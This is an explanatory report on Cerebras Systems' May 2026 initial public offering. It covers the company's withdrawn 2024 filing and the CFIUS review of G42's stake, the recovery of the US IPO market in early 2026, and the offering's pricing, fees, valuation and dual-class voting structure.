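# Cerebras's 2026 share listing as a test of investor demand for AI companies other than Nvidia

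## Cerebras, its first attempt to list, and how a US share offering works

Cerebras Systems is a company in Sunnyvale, California, that designs very large computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI). It filed publicly for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, on 17 April 2026, and its stock began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 14 May. The offering raised $5.55 billion. It drew more attention than its size alone would explain because Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and three far larger companies were preparing to sell shares: SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI venture xAI, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Journalists and investors treated the offering as an early test of stock market demand for AI companies other than Nvidia.

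### The company and its market

Five former colleagues from the server maker SeaMicro, including Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, founded the company. Its prospectus dates its start to 2015, though some press accounts give 2016, the year of its first venture funding. Chipmakers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Cerebras keeps the wafer whole to make a single processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine, which by the company's count is 58 times larger than Nvidia's B200 chip. The first systems reached customers in 2020. In the letter that opens the prospectus, the founders admit that the market was not ready for them, and say this changed with ChatGPT and with the growth of inference (running a trained model to produce answers) in 2025.

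Cerebras sells complete machines to customers who want the hardware on their own premises, often for data security. It also rents out computing from data centers it operates, charging by the month, by the year or by the token, the small unit of text that language models read and write. The rental business came later. In Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy*, Alvaro Filpo of Fabrica Ventures, which invested in 2022, says the original plan to sell machines was a mistake because they were expensive. For shareholders, the rental business provides recurring income, while revenue from machine sales is uneven.

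Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX told Wang, Saini and Biswas in May 2026 that Nvidia led in both training and inference, and that Cerebras was pitching the idea that there was room for specialists with a clear advantage in speed or cost. Cerebras also faced other competitors. In a passage that the newsletter writer Parekh reproduced in *AI*, Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, wrote that buyers could already choose chips from AMD, Google and Amazon, and that Meta and Microsoft were developing their own. Peers also pointed to two start-ups that took a different path from Cerebras. Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia, which hired its top people, and Meta hired a key group of engineers from Graphcore.

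### The 2024 filing and the security review

Cerebras first tried to list in September 2024, when it filed an S-1, the registration statement that a US company must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before an IPO. The main part of an S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts and its risks. Renaissance Capital, a firm that researches IPOs, estimated the likely size of the offering at $800 million. Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024 was $136.4 million, more than ten times the figure for a year earlier, but 87% of it came from one buyer, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. Analysts call this customer concentration, and it appears in almost every later assessment of the company.

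G42 had also agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras stock by 15 April 2025, which would have given it more than 5% of the company. The planned purchase prompted a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led body that checks foreign investments for national security risks. The concern was G42's links to China. G42 had once had close ties to the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, and had to cut them and sign a security agreement with the US government before Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

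The two companies had notified the committee of the deal voluntarily. They then changed its terms to give G42 non-voting shares, argued that the committee had no jurisdiction over such shares, and asked in September 2024 to withdraw the notice. Six months later the committee was still considering that request. CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on* (2025), a Reuters story based on five unnamed sources, explains why. Approval had seemed close in late 2024, but then the administration changed, and the Treasury post that oversees the committee was vacant. Career staff had the authority to clear the deal, but lawyers who work on such cases thought staff would hesitate to approve anything controversial while Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was dismissing thousands of federal workers. Cerebras could in principle have gone ahead with the IPO, but two of the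 sources said this was risky while the fate of G42's stake was unknown, because uncertainty makes it harder to raise money.

Clearance came on 31 March 2025, less than a week after that story. The company said it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). The decision settled whether G42 could own the shares but did not change the company's dependence on G42's orders. The market was also unfavourable for new listings. NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO* noted that only a handful of technology companies had gone public since 2021, and that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing and had listed the week before, fell 7% on the day of the clearance.

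### Withdrawal and the private rounds

For six months after the clearance, Cerebras neither listed nor updated its prospectus. At the end of September 2025 it raised $1.1 billion privately, and on Friday 3 October it asked the SEC to let it withdraw the filing. The only reason it gave was that it did not intend to conduct the offering "at this time". Days earlier, Feldman had said that the new money would not affect the plan to go public, according to Bloomberg's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025).

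Cerebras explained the withdrawal over the weekend. In a statement that SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025) printed in full, the company called the S-1 "stale" and the withdrawal an administrative step that did not affect the timing of its IPO. Feldman admitted that not saying so immediately had been a mistake. According to a CNBC article that Newsio reposted, he wanted a new filing to show better financial results, a revised strategy and investors that the 2024 filing didn't name, such as Tiger Global.

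Much of this is plausible. The newest results in the old prospectus were fifteen months out of date, and the cloud business had developed since then. The security review ended six months before the withdrawal, so it cannot be the direct cause. The statement does not explain why Cerebras withdrew the filing instead of amending it after March. The $1.1 billion is probably part of the reason, because a company with that much new cash can wait for better accounts and a better market.

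Private funding rounds are the main record of what Cerebras was worth before it listed. In a round, a company sells new shares to a few invited investors at a negotiated price, and multiplying that price by the company's total number of shares gives the valuation that newspapers quote. This valuation is less reliable than a stock market price because few people have to agree on it, and because the buyers usually get preferred stock, whose holders are paid before other shareholders if the company is sold at a low price.

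The autumn 2025 round valued Cerebras at $8.1 billion, including the money raised. That makes it hard to believe a claim one of CP24's sources made six months earlier, in March, that the valuation had nearly doubled from about $8 billion. OpenAI then agreed to buy more than $20 billion of computing over several years. After that deal, Tiger Global led a $1 billion round, which The Next Web (2026) dates to February 2026, that valued Cerebras at $23 billion. Investors had paid $14.66 a share in the summer of 2024, while Cerebras was preparing its first filing. They paid $36.23 in the autumn 2025 round and $89.01 in the Tiger Global round. Between those two rounds, the share price rose somewhat less than the valuation because the number of shares also grew.

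G42's role had meanwhile shrunk, at least as an investor. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported on 22 December that G42 was no longer listed among Cerebras's investors and that a new filing was imminent.

### From confidential draft to lock-up

Cerebras began its second attempt by submitting its registration statement to the SEC confidentially, at some point before the public filing of April 2026. SEC staff read a confidential draft and reply with questions, but competitors and customers cannot see it, and a company that gives up at this stage never has to publish its accounts. During Cerebras's first attempt, its reliance on G42 had been public for a year, and the share sale did not go ahead.

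The company next files its S-1 publicly, which US law requires at least 15 days before it starts presenting itself to investors. Cerebras did so on 17 April 2026. The first public version usually leaves the price and number of shares blank, and Cerebras (2026) said in its announcement that it had not decided either. The $2 billion figure that circulated that day came from other sources. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) attributed it to people familiar with the plans, and Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026) gave it as the firm's own estimate. Cerebras's announcement also named Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Barclays and UBS as lead underwriters, the banks that manage the offering, collect orders and help set the price.

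The company amends its S-1 to answer the regulator's questions, and one amendment adds a price range, within which the banks first ask for orders. Cerebras gave its range on 4 May, when it also announced its roadshow, a series of presentations by executives to fund managers. During the roadshow, the banks keep an order book, which records how many shares each investor wants and at what price. When orders exceed the shares on offer, the offering is oversubscribed, and the company can raise the range, as Cerebras did on 11 May. The order book can overstate demand, because orders are not binding until the shares are priced, and a fund that expects to receive a tenth of its order has reason to ask for more than it wants.

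On the evening before trading starts, the company and the lead banks set a single offer price, which may fall outside the price range, and the banks decide how many shares each investor gets. By then, the SEC must have declared the registration effective, which means that the disclosure is in order. The SEC does not judge whether the shares are worth buying, and every prospectus carries a notice of this on its cover. The underwriters then buy the shares at a small discount and resell them at the offer price. Cerebras received about $180.65 for each share that the public bought at $185. The banks also had an over-allotment option, which let them buy up to 15% more shares.

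After that, investors trade with one another. Nasdaq matches buy and sell orders in an opening auction, and the first trade can be far from the offer price. The first-day return is the percentage change from the offer price to the first day's close. For Cerebras it was 68%, but the company received none of that gain because it had already sold its shares at $185.

Most of a newly listed company's shares cannot be sold at first, because founders, employees and early investors sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time, typically six months. This limits the supply of shares in the first weeks, when demand is often highest, so the early price forms while most owners cannot sell. Cerebras lifted its lock-up in stages. According to Axios' *Cerebras success could lead to IPO wave* (2026), about 30 million shares could be sold from the second day of trading, as many as the company had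 sold in the offering. More were to follow after the second-quarter results, and then on six later dates up to the end of October.

In the days around the offering, careful outlets valued Cerebras at $34.4 billion, $56.4 billion and $95 billion because they used different share prices and share counts. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Seeks $4.8 Billion in Upsized US IPO* (2026) reached the lowest figure by multiplying the top of the revised price range, $160, by the shares then outstanding. Reuters' *Cerebras prices IPO at $185 per share to raise $5.55 billion* (2026) used the final price and the fully diluted count, which includes shares that options, stock awards and warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) could create. OpenAI holds a large warrant tied to its purchases of computing. The $95 billion figure matches the fully diluted count multiplied by the first day's closing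 price. More than half of the gap between $34.4 billion and $56.4 billion comes from the different share counts, and the rest from the higher price.

### What the listing could test

Most of those who called the listing a test did so in May, the week Cerebras priced its shares, and they did not all mean the same thing. Between them they raised three questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

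Peers's column in The Information opened by asking how many AI chip designers the public market could support, meaning whether investors would buy a large amount of stock in one other than Nvidia. He expected the offering to be a hit because investors had already looked past CoreWeave's heavy spending, and CoreWeave's shares had risen from $40 to $114 in a little over a year. Peers treated it as a separate and harder question whether there was the same demand for another supplier's chips. An offering can settle in one evening whether investors want the shares, but it is little evidence of demand for the chips, because people may buy a stock for its link to AI without any view on whether the product will sell.

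It was unclear whether the share price would hold once Cerebras reported results. Axios advised watching what happened when insiders began to sell, and cited the design software company Figma as a warning. Figma had also had a huge first day, but by May 2026 its shares had lost more than 80%, according to Morningstar. Eric Vishria of Benchmark, an early investor in Cerebras and a member of its board, compared an IPO to draft day in professional sports, when a good or bad day does not predict an athlete's career. He had an interest in saying so, but Figma's decline supports his point.

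The evidence here comes more slowly, from quarterly reports and above all from how fast Cerebras turns its backlog into revenue. Backlog, or "remaining performance obligations" in accounting terms, is contracted revenue that a company has yet to earn by delivering. Since listing, Cerebras has also reported "core revenue", its own adjusted measure, which differs from revenue under standard accounting rules, so comparisons with the prospectus take some care. *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’ as shares double* (Nolan and Goldman, 2026) refers to a "bellwether" for the whole cycle of investment in AI infrastructure. A share price could confirm that broader claim only over several quarters, if at all.

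*Would the outcome make it easier for other AI companies to list?* Nolan and Goldman also had this in mind when they described the offering as a stress test for the AI listings due later in the year. Rick Heitzmann of the venture firm FirstMark was more optimistic, saying in The Next Web's *Cerebras just had the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake* that the deal would encourage others to follow. Axios noted that a steep fall in the price might instead make small investors wary of the next big AI offering. Nick Smith of Renaissance Capital suggested to Morningstar that Cerebras was going public before bigger names could overshadow it.

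Whether Cerebras influenced other companies' listings is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because it depends on what would have happened without Cerebras. *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Systems Files For US IPO In 2nd Attempt* (Ranasinghe, 2026) treated the April filing as one more sign of a recovery in new listings that was already under way. By the time Cerebras closed its first day, SpaceX had lined up at least 21 banks and was reportedly aiming to list on 12 June, so the result did not affect its decision to go public, though it might have affected its price. Cerebras is more likely to have influenced the smaller AI companies that, as Axios put it, had been content to keep raising money privately and had not yet decided whether to list.

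## The US market for new listings from January to May 2026

Cerebras filed while the market for new listings was recovering quickly. In March companies were putting off listings, and some bankers doubted that certain deals would happen in 2026. By the end of April new shares were trading well above their offer prices, and filings had reached their highest monthly total of the year.

### The slump of February and March

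The US market for new listings began 2026 well. In CFO Brew's *Software sell-off disrupts February IPOs* (2026), Matthew Kennedy, a strategist at Renaissance Capital, recalls that it still looked good on 30 January. His firm expected the market to pass its first big test of the year, but the results fell short of his hopes.

The market for new listings first ran into trouble in software, because investors had begun to fear that AI products would take business from established software companies. *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* (Olson, 2026) traces a market scare in January to Claude Cowork, a service from Anthropic. On 5 February Liftoff Mobile, which sells advertising software for mobile apps, postponed an offering of up to $762 million. Bloomberg's *Blackstone-Backed Liftoff Postpones IPO on Technology Selloff* (2026) links the decision to these fears.

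A week later the broker Clear Street cut its offering from 23.8 million shares at $40 to $44 each to 13 million at $26 to $28, then postponed it within hours (Bloomberg, *Broker Clear Street Postpones IPO Citing Market Conditions*, 2026). It soon dropped the plan. The Brazilian lender Agibank did list, but it sold fewer than half the shares it had first offered, at $12 each instead of $15 to $18, and the shares lost nearly 15% in two days of trading (Srivastava, Kalita and Basil, *Companies rethink IPOs in 2026 as market volatility tests valuations*, 2026).

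War in the Middle East then made investors more nervous. Filings normally pick up in March, but in 2026 they fell below February's level for the first time since the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Dealogic data cited in ION Analytics' *March filing slowdown opens elusive stage for 2Q IPO candidates* (2026). The article lists the crypto exchange Kraken and Motive Technologies among the companies that had delayed, and Cerebras among those that had filed and were watching the market. Matthew Wolfe, a banker at William Blair, said new deals were not starting and many had become less likely to happen that year.

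Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 1Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026) counts 34 IPOs in the quarter, which raised $9.9 billion, compared with 53 that raised $8.5 billion a year earlier. It gives four causes for the slump: the technology sell-off, the war, new turmoil over tariffs, and trouble in private credit (lending to companies by investment funds instead of banks). The review does not rank these causes, but the dates of the postponements give some evidence of their roles. The Daily Upside's *But Wait, There's More* (2026) blamed the Iran war for the delays at Clear Street and Liftoff. However, both had postponed by 12 February, and Renaissance Capital's *February IPO Market Update* (2026) attributes that month's price cuts and postponements to fear of disruption by AI. The war fits the March slowdown better. Neither company mentioned tariffs or private credit, but they gave little explanation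 beyond "market conditions".

Investors never entirely stopped buying new shares. February's 13 IPOs raised about twice the ten-year average for the month and returned 22% on average. By 20 March, however, buyers were losing money on most of the year's new listings, according to the head of Renaissance Capital (Smith, 2026).

### The recovery in April

Renaissance Capital's *April IPO Market Update* (2026) reports that 13 companies raised $7.3 billion in April. That was slightly fewer companies than the ten-year average for the month, but more than double the average amount raised. At the end of April, their shares were on average 34% above the offer price, and all but one had gained. The update also reports that the firm's IPO Index rose 16% that month, compared with 10% for the S&P 500. The index tracks recently listed companies, weighted by market value, and the largest holdings of the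 fund that follows it included CoreWeave and the consumer health company Kenvue. The index's rise therefore mostly reflects companies that listed before 2026.

IPOs in early 2026 were fewer but larger than in the same months of the previous two years. By late April, Dealogic had counted 43 IPOs for the year, worth about $18.2 billion, according to ION Analytics' *Improving market conditions pull IPOs forward but volatility could 'spoil the fun'* (2026). The same months of 2025 had 79 IPOs worth $10.5 billion, and those of 2024 had 66 worth $12.2 billion. The average offering in 2026 was therefore about $420 million, roughly three times the 2025 average.

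Bankers attributed the upturn to share prices being back near record highs, lower volatility, and the fact that most of the recent IPOs had made money. Evan Riley of BNP Paribas added that companies wanted to complete their deals before June, when SpaceX might take up investors' attention.

### Why the trackers disagree

Some press reports from these months describe the market as booming and others as stalled, in large part because counts differ in whether they include blank-check companies, also called SPACs. A SPAC is a shell company that raises money from the public and then looks for a private business to merge with, so SPAC share sales are a poor measure of demand for shares in working companies. Renaissance Capital excludes SPACs, closed-end funds (investment funds that sell a fixed number of shares) and companies worth less than $50 million. The SEC's headline figures include SPACs.

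| Source of the count | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance Capital, without blank-check companies | 53 IPOs, $8.5 billion | 34 IPOs, $9.9 billion |
| SEC, all IPOs | 84 IPOs, $11.8 billion | 99 IPOs, over $22 billion |
| SEC, ordinary companies only | $8.8 billion | $9.9 billion |

Blank-check companies account for almost all the growth in the SEC totals, according to the breakdown in The Texas Lawbook (2026). They raised $11.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. This weakens Charltons Quantum's claim, published with the same totals, that the totals suggested renewed confidence among companies wanting to list. The data firm LSEG put the quarter's total at more than $23 billion, up 91%, and BNN Bloomberg's *Mega IPOs set to test U.S. market depth despite volatility* (2026) cites that figure as a sign of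 strong demand. LSEG's figure probably includes blank-check companies too, because it is so close to the SEC's total.

Leaving out closed-end funds can affect the total just as much. In the last week of April, the investor Bill Ackman listed his firm, Pershing Square, and an affiliated fund, raising $5 billion. Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap* (2026) mentions the deal but does not count it. Including it would have raised Renaissance's April total by more than two-thirds.

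Setting a minimum offering size can even reverse the trend in IPO counts. The accounting firm PwC counted 34 ordinary IPOs in the first half of 2025 and 65 in the first half of 2026 (CFO Dive, 2026). Renaissance Capital's quarterly counts, added together, fell from 97 to 82 over the same periods. PwC probably excludes many of the small offerings that Renaissance Capital includes, and those had become rarer.

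Some of the smaller differences between sources have simple explanations. Dealogic counted nine IPOs in April, against Renaissance Capital's 13, because ION Analytics published Dealogic's figure several days before the month ended. S&P Global (2026) puts the Cerebras offering at $6.4 billion instead of $5.55 billion. The higher figure matches the total with the full over-allotment option included. Including over-allotments would also explain why S&P Global's April total is $8.2 billion for the same number of deals.

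### Expectations of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic

When Cerebras filed, SpaceX was the closest of the three to selling shares. It had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC by 1 April and was on course to list in June, according to *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals* (Lipschultz and Ludlow, 2026). The article's sources said SpaceX could be valued at more than $1.75 trillion and raise up to $75 billion, compared with the record $29 billion raised by Saudi Aramco. Journalists grouped SpaceX with the AI developers, but Bloomberg Intelligence expected xAI to contribute less than $1 billion of the company's nearly $20 billion in revenue in 2026. Most of the revenue came from rockets and satellite internet, so strong demand for the shares would not necessarily mean strong demand for AI.

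OpenAI's timetable was less certain. In January the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was preparing to list in the fourth quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team*. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, still wanted a fourth-quarter listing. *OpenAI IPO* (Malik, 2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, said that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, thought the company would not be ready in 2026. Investors had just valued OpenAI at $852 billion in a private round, and Reuters' *OpenAI will reserve portion of IPO shares for retail investors* (2026) repeated an earlier report that an IPO could value it at up to $1 trillion.

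Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) reported in late March that Anthropic was considering a listing as soon as October. Bankers competing for the work expected the listing to raise more than $60 billion, according to Pau and Muppidi in *Anthropic Discusses Going Public as Soon as the Fourth Quarter*. That estimate may be high, since banks hoping to win a deal have little reason to suggest a low number. Anthropic's reported valuation was also changing quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic is considering a funding round* described talks that spring about raising money at a valuation of more than $900 billion, which would have put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

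By Renaissance Capital's quarterly figures, all US IPOs of 2024 and 2025 together raised about $74 billion, slightly less than SpaceX alone hoped to raise, and did raise in June. Bankers disagreed in March about how a deal of that size would affect other listings. Some told ION Analytics that it would use up investors' attention and money, and others thought it would draw buyers to related industries. After the Cerebras debut, the venture investor Sam Lessin took the more pessimistic view, telling CNBC that it was hard to care about anything other than these three companies, according to The Next Web.

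### Whether Cerebras led the recovery or followed it

The US market for new listings recovered in the week before Cerebras filed on 17 April. The Renaissance IPO Index was down 4.5% for the year on 9 April, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap* (2026), and up 5.7% by 16 April. It gained about 11% in that week and only about 2% more in the next. Five companies had also just sold $4.5 billion of shares, according to Renaissance Capital's summary of the week, and all five were trading at least 20% above their offer prices.

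Filings follow a similar pattern. Excluding blank-check companies, twelve companies filed in the week before Cerebras did, and ten, including Cerebras, filed in the week it did. Liftoff, which had withdrawn two months earlier, filed again on the same day as Cerebras. Only three companies filed the following week, according to Renaissance Capital's recap of 24 April. This drop is weak evidence that Cerebras had no influence, because companies need months to prepare a filing and could not have responded within days. The twelve earlier filings do show that the rush had started without Cerebras.

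Cerebras had also been waiting for better market conditions. Four people familiar with its plans told ION Analytics that it might launch the offering as early as April, depending on conditions (*Cerebras works toward 2Q IPO launch as business scaled significantly*). Bloomberg had reported the confidential filing in March, so the public filing was little surprise to investors. The bankers who explained the April rush attributed it to calmer markets and to SpaceX, though the March report may also have encouraged other companies. Cerebras could have had a larger effect on those companies once its shares were trading and they could see what investors would pay.

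### A recovery in new listings or in demand for AI

The companies that did well in April were mainly in power equipment, defense and biotechnology. Madison Air, which makes ventilation and cooling equipment, raised $2.2 billion in the year's largest offering until then. Arxis, which makes defense electronics, raised $1.1 billion, and X-Energy, which develops nuclear reactors, raised $1.0 billion. Kailera Therapeutics, which develops obesity drugs, performed best in the week Cerebras filed, and its shares rose 63% on their first day. Few software companies went public. Steven Halperin of the investment bank Moelis told ION Analytics that it would be hard to persuade a company to list while the shares of similar public companies were down.

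Fear of AI hurt software companies, while spending on data centers helped the companies that supply them with power and cooling. Madison Air and X-Energy benefited from that spending and together raised over 40% of April's total. Forgent, the only company to raise more than $1 billion in the first quarter, makes electrical equipment for data centers and other customers. Investors were therefore already investing in the construction boom behind AI, but none of these companies sold AI chips or models. Kailera's success was unrelated to AI, and investors in Arxis had other reasons to buy, such as rising defense budgets.

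A direct sign of demand also came in March, during the worst part of the slump. A fund from the investment company Fundrise listed its shares, and within days they traded at more than four times the value of the fund's assets, which included stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. Smith took this as proof that buyers still wanted the right growth companies. But a similar fund from the broker Robinhood traded below the value of its assets, so the enthusiasm for Fundrise's fund may have had as much to do with its particular stakes, or with a shortage of its shares, as with AI in general.

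Nearly every new listing rose in April, so that month's returns don't show whether investors wanted AI companies in particular or new shares in general. May is more useful, because its IPOs returned only 5% on average and about half of them ended the month above their offer price, according to Renaissance Capital's *May IPO Market Update* (2026). The juice maker Suja Life and the medical device company Mobia Medical fell soon after listing, and so did the ambulance operator GMR Solutions, even though it had cut its price. But the three offerings of more than $1 billion all had a link to AI, and all finished the month with solid gains. They were Cerebras, the geothermal energy company Fervo and a Blackstone trust that owns data centers. Smith wrote on 17 May, in Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Winners & Losers* (2026), that AI had "just" become the dominant force in the IPO market, a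 month after the recovery began.

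## The offering's terms and its three classes of shares

The registration statement of 17 April identified who would run the offering and who would control the company afterwards, but did not give a price. Its *Description of Capital Stock* section gave the votes attached to each class of shares and the rules for converting one class into another, but left the numbers of shares blank.

### How the price and size changed

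Cerebras gave its first figures on 4 May in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and raised them a week later in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The final terms are in the prospectus Cerebras (2026) issued on 13 May.

| Document | Shares offered | Price a share | Over-allotment option | Gross proceeds without the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public filing, 17 April | not given | not given | not given | not given |
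| First amendment, 4 May | 28 million | $115 to $125 | 4.2 million | $3.22 billion to $3.50 billion |
| Second amendment, 11 May | 30 million | $150 to $160 | 4.5 million | $4.50 billion to $4.80 billion |
| Final prospectus, 13 May | 30 million | $185 | 4.5 million | $5.55 billion |

Even at the bottom of the first price range, the offering would have raised far more than the $2 billion that outsiders had estimated in April. The final terms included 7% more shares than first proposed, at a price 54% above the middle of that range. Investors had ordered more than 20 times the shares available, according to Quartz (2026), and Cerebras responded almost entirely by raising the price. This benefited existing owners by limiting dilution, since the company would have had to sell about 46 million shares at $120 each to raise the same $5.55 billion.

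On 15 May Cerebras (2026) announced that the banks had used their over-allotment option in full, which raised the offering's total from $5.55 billion to about $6.38 billion, for 34.5 million shares. Underwriters typically sell these extra shares to investors before they own them. They use the option to cover what they owe if the price rises, but if it falls they can buy the shares on the market, which also supports the price. Cerebras shares opened at $350, so buying on the market would have cost the banks nearly twice as much as using the option.

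Cerebras issued new shares for the entire offering. No founder, employee or fund sold stock in it, so the company received all the proceeds, less fees and expenses.

### The banks and their fee

The underwriters' discount was $4.3475 a share, or 2.35% of the price. That comes to $130.4 million on 30 million shares and $150.0 million with the option.

The customary underwriting fee for a medium-sized US offering is 7%. Hsuan-Chi Chen and Jay Ritter found in *The Seven Percent Solution* (2000) that more than 90% of then-recent deals raising $20 million to $80 million had paid exactly 7%. Larger companies can bargain for less, and Facebook paid about 1.1% when it raised $16 billion in 2012. At 7%, Cerebras's fee would have been $388.5 million. The rate it paid was low by ordinary standards, though not by those of the very largest offerings.

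Besides the discount, Cerebras gave some of the banks a right of first refusal to help manage any further share sale until September 2026. Under the rules of FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, that right counts as compensation worth 1% of the offering, or $55.5 million, although it costs Cerebras nothing unless it sells more shares.

Morgan Stanley took 9.8 million of the 30 million shares, Citigroup and Barclays 5.9 million each, and UBS 3.3 million, which together made up 83% of the offering. When Cerebras (2026) launched the offering on 4 May, it added Credit Agricole, MUFG and First Citizens as co-managers. All three, like the six largest underwriters, were lenders under a credit line that Cerebras had signed in April. Credit Agricole and First Citizens bought no shares. Credit Agricole was a financial adviser, for a fee of up to 1.67% of the underwriters' discount, or about $2.2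 million. Banks often compete for places in an offering by lending to the company first, and this list fits that pattern.

### Reserved shares and the use of the money

Cerebras had the underwriters reserve up to 1.5 million shares, 5% of the offering, for some long-serving employees and people chosen by its management, who could include business contacts and the friends and family of managers and staff. These buyers paid the same $185 as other investors in the offering but did not have to compete for an allocation. The lock-up did not cover their reserved shares unless they were already bound by one. The stock closed its first day at $311.07, according to JBizNews' *Cerebras Lights Up Wall Street With 68% Debut, Mints Two Billionaires*. If buyers took up all the reserved shares, their combined paper gain at the close was about $189 million.

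After fees and about $11 million of expenses, Cerebras expected to keep $5.41 billion, or $6.22 billion if the underwriters exercised their option in full. The prospectus lists only broad uses for the money: "general corporate purposes", including running costs and capital spending, and possibly acquisitions, though none had been agreed. Investors had to trust management's judgment about how to spend most of it.

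The only item with a precise amount is $416.1 million for taxes on employees' stock awards. Cerebras had paid staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once certain conditions are met. The IPO met the last condition for many of these units, so 4.8 million shares came due at once. Employees owe income tax on such shares when they receive them. Cerebras held back 2.25 million of the shares and paid the tax authorities their value in cash, at $185 each. Employees did not have to sell stock to pay the tax, and the company issued fewer shares, but about 8% of the net proceeds went to pay for past work.

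### What the company was worth at $185

According to the prospectus, Cerebras had 215.1 million shares outstanding after the offering. At $185 each, they were worth $39.8 billion. The count starts from the total at the end of 2025 and leaves out other shares Cerebras had issued since then or might have to issue later. The table adds these one group at a time.

| Shares added | Millions added | Running total, millions | Value at $185 |
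|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the offering | | 215.1 | $39.8 billion |
| Class N shares issued since the end of 2025 | 3.7 | 218.8 | $40.5 billion |
| Employees' stock options | 28.4 | 247.2 | $45.7 billion |
| Restricted stock units not yet paid out | 15.7 | 262.8 | $48.6 billion |
| Founders' awards with market-based conditions | 9.0 | 271.8 | $50.3 billion |
| OpenAI's warrant | 33.4 | 305.3 | $56.5 billion |
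| A second warrant, at $100 a share | 2.7 | 308.0 | $57.0 billion |

The last two rows are close to the $56.4 billion Reuters published. The 4.5 million shares in the over-allotment option would add $0.8 billion to every row.

A figure near $49 billion, which includes the ordinary staff awards but no warrants, is probably closer than either end of the table to what investors were valuing that evening. The $39.8 billion figure leaves out options that let employees buy shares for $4.97 on average, which almost anyone would use with the stock at $185. The $57.0 billion figure includes founders' awards that may never pay out and the whole of OpenAI's warrant, most of which depends on how much computing OpenAI takes. It also leaves out the $270 million that the holder of the second warrant would have to pay. OpenAI would pay only $334 for all 33.4 million of its shares, at $0.00001 each. Which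 shares are counted matters just as much at the first day's close, when the outstanding shares were worth $67 billion and the fully diluted total about $96 billion.

Comparing valuations based on different share counts can also exaggerate early investors' gains. The news site Parameter compared a fully diluted value of about $56 billion with the $23 billion valuation in the February private round and reported an increase of more than 140%. But a share bought in that round for $89.01 was worth $185 at the offering, a gain of 108%. The rest of the increase came from additional shares, including the 30 million that Cerebras had just sold.

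Buyers also paid far more than the value of the company's assets. After the offering, Cerebras's tangible assets, less debts, were worth $29.51 a share. The remaining $155.49 of the price was a payment for expected growth. The new investors supplied roughly three-quarters of all the money ever paid for Cerebras stock, if the private investors' preferred stock is counted at its balance-sheet value of $1.93 billion. A table in the prospectus puts the new investors' portion at 85.5%, apparently by mistake. It lists the earlier shareholders' payments as $938.6 million, which is the company's net tangible assets before the offering. Cerebras had raised more than that in the autumn 2025 round alone.

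### Votes

The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Existing shareholders, except holders of non-voting stock, received Class B shares, which carry 20 votes each. All three classes have the same claim on dividends and the company's assets.

The 30 million Class A shares had 30 million votes, and the 185.1 million Class B shares had 3,702 million, or 99.2% of the total. The new investors owned 13.9% of the company but controlled only 0.8% of the votes. The over-allotment shares raised their share of the votes to 0.9%.

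No single shareholder controlled Cerebras when it listed, although shares with unequal votes often keep a founder in control. Andrew Feldman, a founder, had 5.4% of the votes. The fund manager Fidelity had the most, 10.9%, followed by the venture capital firms Benchmark with 9.4% and Foundation Capital with 8.2%. Together, the directors, executives and holders of more than 5% had 50.8% of the votes. The listing also ended an agreement that had required the main shareholders to vote together when electing directors.

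The prospectus gives this group's share of the stock as 38.1%, which doesn't fit with its 50.8% of the votes. The individual holdings in the ownership table add up to about 97 million shares, or 44% of the stock, which does produce that share of the votes. The gap between ownership and control was therefore smaller at the start than the prospectus suggests.

### How Class B shares expire

Holders can convert Class B shares to Class A at any time. Class B shares also convert automatically when sold, with exceptions for estate planning and for transfers among the founders and entities they control. As early investors sell, each remaining Class B holder's share of the vote grows. Class B keeps a majority of the votes until it falls below one share in 21, or 4.8% of the stock.

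Venture capital funds eventually have to sell their shares or pass them on to their own investors, while founders can keep theirs for decades. Feldman and his co-founder Sean Lie together had about 15.5 million shares, including options they could already exercise. If every other Class B holder sold and the total number of shares stayed the same, the two men would own about 7% of the company and have 60% of the votes. Cerebras warns in general terms that this could happen, and adds that if one shareholder or group held more than half of the votes, the company could claim an exemption from Nasdaq's rule that most directors must be independent.

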